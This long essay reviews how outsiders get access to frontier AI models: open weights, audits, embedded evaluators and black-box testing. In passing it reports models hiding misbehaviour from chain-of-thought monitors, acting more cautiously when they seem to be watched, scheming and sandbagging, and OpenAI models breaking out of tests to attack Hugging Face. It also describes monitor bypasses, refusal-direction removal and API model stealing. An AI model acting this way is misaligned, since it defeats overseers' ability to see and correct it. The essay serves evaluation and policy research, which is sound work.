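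Some pressures, however, favor giving outsiders access. Companies earn money by selling access to good models, and the author put the chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale at only about 10%. One commenter expects companies to trust their own employees less and build more secure ways for them to use and fine-tune models. This should also make it cheaper and safer to let outsiders in. But government involvement may lengthen the delay. Another commenter noted that giving outsiders a model before its release might now require official approval, which it had not in the past.

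Developers can also point out that they use the time before release to test a model and build its safeguards. Ending the delay would mean releasing models before anyone had finished checking them, which safety researchers would have little reason to want. A better answer is to give selected outsiders access during this period, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. But evaluators usually get this access to study the model, and they may not be allowed to use it to speed up their own research. Early access also does little for independent researchers without a contract, who may have to wait until the company has already decided that the model is safe.

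### Hidden reasoning removes evidence

A model's chain of thought can reveal a problem that its final answer does not. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then misbehaved in other ways. In 40 to 80% of the responses that the researchers counted as misaligned, the model reasoned towards something harmful but gave an acceptable final answer. A tester who could see only the answers would have passed all of those responses. Someone testing GPT-5 through the API is in nearly the same position, because they can see at most a summary of its chain of thought.

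Hiding the reasoning can also interfere with simpler checks. Chauvin and colleagues could not use their change-detection method on two gpt-oss endpoints run by Amazon because the service did not return the reasoning and they could not see the model's first token.

On the other hand, evaluators would be unwise to rely on a model's reasoning text alone. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open-weight model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it unrelated questions, such as whether it would accept being shut down. Even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, the model's answers were no worse than those of a version trained only on good advice. But measurements inside the network showed that the model had changed, and when Kaplan switched off its reasoning, the answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful training advice rose. The reasoning text was about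 as benign as the answers, so it showed little sign of the change. To detect it, an evaluator would have needed to look inside the model or turn off its reasoning. Users of a closed model can turn off reasoning only if the developer offers that setting.

There is also a decent argument for hiding raw reasoning from the public. Kaplan describes work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model during training whenever a monitor caught it planning to misbehave. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write innocent-looking reasoning. A company that showed users the raw reasoning would be under pressure to train away anything embarrassing, and could easily make the reasoning useless as evidence of misbehaviour.

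But this is a weak reason to hide the text from evaluators, who can read it without publishing it. OpenAI accepted this when it gave several outside testers of GPT-5 the raw chain of thought. Baker's result also means that those testers needed to know whether OpenAI had trained the model to make its reasoning look good. METR, one of the testers, had to rely on what OpenAI told it about that.

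## The case for releasing weights, and how much control closure keeps

Publishing a model's weights removes several of these obstacles. Researchers who hold a copy can read the model's full reasoning and repeat an experiment years later, without needing an account that a provider could suspend. Others can check the result on an identical copy.

People also want open weights for other reasons. In his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert, a researcher who builds such models, lists freedom, commercial interest and the fear that a few companies will control a very powerful technology. A business that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data to anyone. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the business can build on a model the provider cannot change or discontinue. Customers who lost Fable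 5 overnight in June 2026 had no such guarantee. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses with little commercial appeal, such as speech models for the Māori language and a model that diagnoses diseased cassava plants on phones with no signal.

Defenders can also use open models. Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 attack on its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article replied that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

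Open weights can still come with conditions. Lambert notes that the licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot could sue a business that ignored this requirement, but it could not switch off that business's copy of the model.

### Safety research on open models

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced refusals in 13 open-weight chat models to a single pattern in each model's internal activity. When they suppressed the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This showed how shallow the models' safety training was, but it also gave anyone with the weights an easy way to make an unrestricted model.

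In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer could make an open model safer by never teaching it dangerous material. They filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to teach them the missing knowledge, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this experiment on GPT-5, because it requires control of the training data as well as the weights.

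### What the weights leave out

Most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A few projects, including the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2, publish their data and code.

OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss than about GPT-5, but not everything. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 116.8 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train. It describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Someone who has the weights cannot work out which documents OpenAI removed from the data or whether it ran tests it did not report. The weights also don't show how OpenAI uses its unreleased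 models. Even if a company published all its weights, outsiders would still have questions that only its records and staff could answer.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. Releasing a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium adds almost no risk if anyone can find the same explanation with a search engine. The release adds a great deal of risk if the model can also work out why a novice's last three attempts failed and no other available tool can.

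*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the test. The analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research, they found too little evidence to estimate how much open models add to the risk of cyberattacks or bioweapons, and that people who disagreed had often worked on different steps with different assumptions.

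A lack of evidence for added risk does not show that the risk is small, and a developer that guesses wrong cannot recall a released model. A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further, and recommends the most intensive checks for an open model that would exceed the best closed ones.

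The test can also miss risk that builds up as many companies release models. Suppose five companies take turns publishing a model slightly better than the last. Each can truthfully say that its release added little risk, yet the fifth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, warn about this and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk too.

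### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the worst that somebody could do with gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best methods. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusals to nearly zero while preserving its abilities. They trained one version further on biology, with web browsing, and another on hacking exercises.

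To judge absolute risk, OpenAI compared altered versions of gpt-oss with o3, an older closed model that it had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It roughly matched o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The hacking version scored below o3 and failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. To judge marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that at least one of them already came close to it on most biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

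The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This raises their estimate of the risk that gpt-oss adds. Other limits could make the estimate too low. For example, the training data covered few real-world hacking problems, and an attacker might build better tools around the model.

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to criticise the method. METR (2025) describes a narrow assignment in which reviewers could suggest better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, or additional tests, as long as OpenAI could carry them out within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR initially received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on a different model, o4-mini.

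METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The earlier o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not this one, so the result could strongly affect whether a model counted as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test for errors and train gpt-oss on more similar material. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores, reran all the models, and added training on procedures into which o3 had inserted mistakes.

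OpenAI also stated its assumptions about the attacker and showed, for one test, how results changed with more computing power. When METR asked for data on refusals, OpenAI reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing. This helps readers tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for a High rating, but OpenAI did not do so. It said it weighs all the evidence together, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them. Readers can therefore see how gpt-oss scored but not what score would have stopped the release.

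OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The table also shows that OpenAI ran only two of the six additional evaluations METR suggested. OpenAI had to approve METR's account, and asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. The review clearly improved the experiment, but METR had no say over the standard OpenAI used to judge the result.

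### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed model's safeguards stop protecting against a capability once somebody publishes an open model that has it. The most recent estimate of how long this takes is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026). Raschka uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines results from many tests. For each leading open model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score and counts the days since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model.

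Three months is towards the low end of the estimates. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, but it counted an open model as caught up unless the closed one's lead was statistically significant. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI plausibly suggests that the difference arises because developers of open models tune them more aggressively to well-known tests.

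The lag also varies by ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for hacking at six to seven months. AISI had measured four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated lag was five months on AISI's short hacking tasks, while the US institute CAISI (2026) estimated about eight months overall.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so in about 20. But it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

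All these estimates count from a closed model's public release. The developer may have had the model for months by then, so the delay between a company first having a capability and everyone having it is longer than estimated.

Kimi K2.6, an open model released about eight months after GPT-5, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above GPT-5's 150.0. Publishing GPT-5's weights now might therefore add little to what people can do, and it would let researchers keep checking findings about the model after OpenAI shuts down the dated version this month. A general score can't show whether this holds for biology, so OpenAI would need to fine-tune GPT-5 and test it there, as it did with gpt-oss. But the safety argument for withholding a model weakens as the model ages, and OpenAI could repeat the assessment each time it retires one.

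### Copying a closed model

Closed models may be helping to train their open rivals. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the replies of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. By June Anthropic had also accused operators linked to Alibaba, and its allegations covered at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

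In September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, calling distillation the core of their AI development. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime told the state-run Global Times that distillation is a common technique and that such allegations were meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article also noted that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment.

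The accusations come from several sources and are detailed enough to take seriously, but they do not establish how much distillation helped. SCSP, a US think tank that favours stronger countermeasures, acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from Chinese engineers' own progress. Some of the agencies' details look doubtful. They date DeepSeek's distillation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model came out in August and September 2025. They also say Moonshot used significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, yet Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3. Data gathered in that time could have improved the last stage of training but can hardly account for most of K3's abilities.

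Distillation also has limits as a way to copy a model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weaker results at hacking. This is plausible because a model trained on another model's replies learns little about subjects where filters block those replies. Filters may therefore slow the copying of dangerous skills more than the copying of ordinary ones.

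Efforts to stop distillation could make outside testing less reliable. The three agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' replies to accounts they suspect of distillation. An independent researcher who sends thousands of automated prompts can look much like a distiller, and might unknowingly publish results based on altered replies.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, describes how they recovered part of a model through an API. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every possible token. If the list has 1,024 numbers, the tens of thousands of scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. The researchers collected the scores for enough prompts to count these ways, which gave them the length of the list. They could also reconstruct the last layer, up to an unknown change of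 coordinates. This cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models, and they estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block or hinder the attack. The last layer alone is not enough to run a copy of a model, so the attack threatened the secrecy of a model's design much more than control over its use.

Somebody who gains access to a model's full weights can copy them quickly. The larger gpt-oss model is about 61 gibibytes, which takes around nine minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At the same compression, a model with a trillion weights would take a little over an hour. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights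 and judged that protecting them against the most capable states would require much more work. A state that succeeded would probably keep its copy secret, so estimates based on published models would not reflect the theft.

### What a delay is worth

Keeping weights closed has delayed the spread of capabilities but not prevented it, at least for capabilities that companies sell to the public. The delay has recently been around three to eight months by most measures, and it depends largely on companies that American developers do not control. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, had open weights in August 2026, and seven of those were Chinese. If these companies stopped publishing their best models, closure would delay the spread of capabilities for longer.

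AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. In October Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders with an equally capable model several months earlier could have found some of those flaws and distributed the fixes before attackers had such a model. A few months is enough time to update a browser, though replacing the cryptography in every bank and hospital would take far longer.

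In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six, but noted that "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more each month. A shorter lag can therefore still leave attackers with a much weaker model than defenders have.

Closure gives the developer the same head start over outside researchers. They can study a similar capability in an open model that catches up six months later, but that cannot show them whether the closed model was safe when its developer released it. Outsiders have to examine the closed model itself to find that out in time.

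## The case for confidential audits by outsiders

A developer could keep its models closed to the public but show confidential information about them to a few qualified outsiders. These auditors would keep most of the information secret and publish their conclusions, so that nobody else had to rely on the company's word. Developers already accept a mild version of this. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says outside assessments can help build confidence in safety claims "in appropriate contexts", which in practice lets each company decide which contexts are appropriate.

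*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with 48 authors led by Miles Brundage of the organisation AVERI, makes a more demanding proposal. Several of the authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits. The paper defines an audit as both verifying what a developer says about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep access to non-public information. The paper includes the evaluation because a company that claimed only to have "thought about safety" before a release would easily pass the verification.

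The paper favours publishing more, but doubts that publication can ever be enough. Some details have to stay secret. In biology, for example, even the questions and answers in a test of dangerous knowledge may be unsafe to publish, and few readers could judge them anyway. A company that reports on itself also has reasons to understate bad results. As a warning, the paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX. The US regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts itself, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

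It also argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading about the rest of the company. A chat app may be well protected while an internal tool built on the same model has far wider permissions. A company may also guard its public API carefully but leave its weights easy to steal.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. The cost estimates in the table are very rough.

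| Level | Duration | What auditors examine, and with what access | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through an API, with chains of thought, token probabilities and the option to turn filters off; a few internal documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
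| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | One or more systems and wider company practice, with grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, decision records and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, with white-box access, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
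| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus the chips and data centres themselves, through several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company says that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. At AAL-1, auditors might spend three weeks testing the model with their own private questions and with its filters off. If they found nothing, they could report that three weeks of testing had produced no evidence of serious help. That finding is much weaker than the company's claim, because a more skilful tester might have got more out of the model, and the auditors would have only the company's word that it would release the version they had tested.

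At AAL-2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own biology tests to see whether it had reported only the flattering results. They would look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and compare statistical signatures to confirm that the tested model matched the one on sale. They would also ask staff how the company really decided to release the model. The auditors could then say that the company had tested the model as it described and had followed its own rules. They would still be assuming that their samples were typical and that the company was not hiding a more dangerous version.

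At AAL-3, auditors would test that assumption by tracking the company's use of computing power, since a large unexplained block could mean an undisclosed training run. They could also search the training data for dangerous material. If the company made a significant change to the model or its filters, the auditors' conclusion would automatically lapse until they had looked again.

At AAL-4, auditors allow for the possibility that the company is actively trying to cheat. They take sample chips apart to look for tampering, arrive without warning and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. In the paper, this level is meant for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would rely on the other's honesty.

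The higher levels mainly add confidence that the auditors have seen everything and that the company has told the truth. They are less useful for learning what a novice could do with the model in a laboratory. If the biology test is a poor guide to that, an AAL-4 audit would make people very confident in the test result without making it a better guide.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It classified a few existing reviews as AAL-1, predicted that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and speculated that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow during 2027 with heavy investment in the technology.

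METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went partway from the first level to the second. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release a model. But much of the information came from the companies' answers to a questionnaire, so METR still depended heavily on what they chose to disclose.

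### Evaluators inside the building

Developers now have AI agents write code, run experiments and help train other models. A questionnaire is a weak tool for studying this internal use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues from the research institute GovAI, argues that outsiders cannot judge the resulting risks through an API. The danger depends on what the agents can access inside the company and whether anyone would notice if they misused it, which outsiders cannot learn by prompting a model.

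Advocates' best evidence for confidential audits is a pilot from March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors its internal agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, and changing one setting removed the label. It also missed the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. Anthropic fixed that bug within a day of hearing about it. Both flaws were in the software around the model, so an evaluator who could only send the model prompts might never have found them.

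A company could build a replica of its systems for evaluators to test remotely, but the evaluators would struggle to confirm that it matched the original, and it would soon be out of date. Summary figures can also mislead. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors that read agents' chains of thought were not running during the cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's models broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July.

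Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which evaluators usually work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. They list seven questions for the two sides to settle: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms they work under, what they publish, and whom they tell about serious problems.

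Under the paper's proposal, evaluators would examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether the models show signs of deception or other misaligned behaviour. They would gather information from systems, staff and documents, because each can expose gaps in the others. They would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refused a request would have to explain why.

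The paper recommends that evaluators stay continuously. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something interesting, and their findings soon become outdated because companies keep changing their agents' tools and permissions. A flexible visit lasts until the evaluators have answered their questions, though they and the company may disagree about when that is. If the company decides when visits happen, it can choose times when it expects a good result. Surprise visits would prevent this, but a company cannot easily vet people and set up secure laptops for them without notice. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, the paper's second choice is regular reviews of flexible length, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.

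The company and the evaluators would agree in advance on access, the handling of secrets, and the evaluators' independence and protection from lawsuits. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months, including their evidence, the limits of their work and any recommendations the company had not yet acted on. The company could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing ones, and it would publish its own response.

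Evaluators would take serious concerns first to a named senior employee accountable for the company's response and then, if the problem remained, to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would eventually like a government body to hear about the worst cases, but they leave this out of their starting recommendations and acknowledge it may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary. For now, an evaluator whom the board ignored could do little except publish. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

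### Financial auditors and bank examiners

Supporters of these proposals often point to finance, where outsiders have long examined very sensitive records without ruining the companies involved. This is good evidence that confidential audits are possible, but AI evaluators have very little of the legal backing that financial auditors and bank examiners have.

In the United States, a firm that audits listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed. The board sets standards, inspects audits and can punish firms that do them badly. A firm must disclose in writing any relationship that might affect its independence, both before taking on a client and every year after. Senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a top financial job at a client. Investors can sue an auditor over a misleading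 opinion. If a company withholds records, the auditor can qualify its opinion or decline to give one, which is serious for a company that wants to sell shares.

Nobody needs a licence to evaluate AI models, and no oversight board inspects the evaluators. In September the White House announced an accord under which AI companies would bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with checks of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

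Finance also shows that rules and licences do not guarantee good audits. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong incentive to please Enron. Auditors still have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, although much of the public believes a clean audit rules it out.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes three measures to avoid the same mistakes. An oversight board would supervise AI auditors, lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and at AAL-3 the auditor's payment would come from a source other than that company. Dependence on a few clients will be harder to avoid. In other fields, regulators start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% from each, and there are not many more than five frontier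 developers.

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop, but AI auditors have no comparable agreed criteria. Existing laws mostly require a developer to have a safety policy and specify little about its contents.

Bank examiners are the closer parallel for embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. They work for the government, so the bank cannot turn them away, and their employer can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. An embedded AI evaluator works at the developer's invitation, under a contract, and cannot order the developer to do anything. Bank regulators generally keep examination reports confidential and act on the findings themselves. AI evaluators rely on publicity for influence,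 so the right to publish matters much more to them than to bank examiners.

The lack of clear liability rules may discourage audits. Evaluators are small organisations, and a developer's lawsuit over an unfavourable report could ruin one. They may sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a safe harbour that would protect auditors who follow recognised standards but still leave people harmed by a model with someone to sue.

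Developers worry that an AI audit could be used as evidence against the company that agreed to it. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While audits are voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing them, which is a decent argument for requiring every developer to have one.

### Doubts about audits

An audit can reassure people without telling them much. Desai describes a company that agrees a narrow scope with its evaluator and gets a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. Embedding auditors in a company can also make them less independent. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects auditors with a badge and a desk to join the staff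 for Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Defenders of embedded evaluation usually reply that a report should state its scope, exclusions and level of assurance, and that colleagues who work elsewhere should check the embedded team's findings. Companies could also rotate evaluators, but they would then lose people who understand their systems. These measures would help, and keeping evaluators at a distance also has drawbacks. Chiodo himself says that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. METR's pilot shows that a visitor with inside access can find serious flaws and report them. But it lasted only three weeks, so it doesn't show how years of working inside a company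 would affect an evaluator's judgement.

A more immediate problem is that very few people can do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* names four specialist private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government institutes as examples of a small field. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would examine, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* adds that evaluators often get little time, so they cannot always do their best work.

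How bad the shortage is depends on what an audit has to cover. Placing ten permanent evaluators at each of five companies would take fifty people, a difficult but plausible number to recruit. Chiodo would require an audit team to have a counterpart for every role in the development team, a much higher standard that nobody could meet soon. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academics, accrediting auditors by speciality and letting a lead auditor hire subcontractors for subjects such as biology. It also notes that independent laboratories for testing consumer products multiplied once enough companies wanted their services. That is encouraging for the long run, but those laboratories had decades to develop their methods, while AI developers release new models every few months.

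A model may behave differently when an examiner is looking, unlike a bank's accounts. In August the AI lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person seemed to work for an AI lab. An evaluator using a company account might therefore get more cautious answers than a customer would. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do so visibly.

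Apollo Research (2026) treats the wider problem, a model's awareness that it is being tested, as a challenge for evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code tells developers to minimise the risk of deception during tests and to leave a safety margin for what the tests might miss. That is sensible, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

Inside access is a partial remedy. Charnock and colleagues note that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own, can increase during training and then become hidden, so evaluators should test versions saved during training as well as the finished model. Evaluators could also read records of the model's ordinary work. Chiodo favours sampling a model's behaviour when it does not think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples do not let evaluators anticipate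 new problems.

Auditors can check a company's conduct even when they cannot fully trust a model's answers. They can find out whether the company's monitors were running, whether it released the version it had tested, and whether managers overrode a warning. These findings would not prove that a model was safe, but outsiders currently have no good way to get them.

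## How much access an evaluator needs, and how to give it securely

Developers hesitate to give evaluators deep access because it takes staff time and might expose secrets. Evaluators want it because they fear missing something dangerous. Researchers have argued for several years about how much access is enough, but have only recently begun to measure what each kind adds. So far the answer depends heavily on what the evaluator is trying to find out.

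### The argument about black-box testing

Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators who can only send prompts cannot conduct a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Without further assumptions, no number of good replies proves that a model can't fail. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

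Seeing inside the model helps with these problems. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. An evaluator limited to prompts can only collect conversations and look for pandering in them. Access to the model's internal activity also lets the evaluator train a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though this isn't proof, since a better classifier might succeed. Evaluators can also alter the internal activity, which may expose faults that nobody has found a prompt to trigger.

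The developer's records matter too. A developer may spend weeks or months finding good settings for fine-tuning. An evaluator who has to start from scratch may fine-tune the model badly and underestimate what it can do.

Testers without inside access can still develop attacks on an open-weight model and then try them on closed ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

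Cen and Alur ask whether an auditor most needs access to the training data, the training procedure, the system's "skeleton" (its design without the weights) or the finished model. Two developers could train on the same data and get models that behave very differently, because the result also depends on the design, the settings and the random starting weights. Knowing only the procedure or only the skeleton leaves the same uncertainty. An auditor therefore has to examine the finished model to learn how it behaves, and the least intrusive way to do so is to send it prompts. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor needs at least this black-box access.

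They do not dismiss the other kinds. Around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave reactions, such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen what Facebook was training the system to maximise could have questioned that weighting much earlier.

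Cen and Alur propose deciding when an auditor needs more than prompts by treating the audit as a statistical test. The auditor writes down the requirement, decides which side gets the benefit of the doubt, sets an acceptable risk of error and asks whether the available evidence could show if the requirement is met.

Suppose a rule says that a model may give dangerous help in at most one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. If the auditor presumes that the model complies and the developer allows only 100 queries, the model will most likely pass even if it fails five times as often as the rule permits. The developer therefore benefits from giving little access. If the auditor instead presumes that the model breaks the rule, the developer has to supply enough evidence to clear it, and so has a good reason to allow more queries. At the usual 5% risk of error, clearing the model takes about 3,000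 queries with no failures. If no practical number of queries could settle the question, the auditor needs another kind of evidence.

The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. They differ more on how far to trust what a model does in a test. Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. Models can act differently when the person asking seems to work for an AI lab, and a dishonest developer could give the auditor answers that its real product would not give. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as future work.

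### Measuring what access adds

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game that Samuel Marks and others ran in 2025, in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to an API did not. This supports the case for deep access, but it doesn't show whether the weights, the data or both made the difference, and a developer might be willing to share one but not the other.

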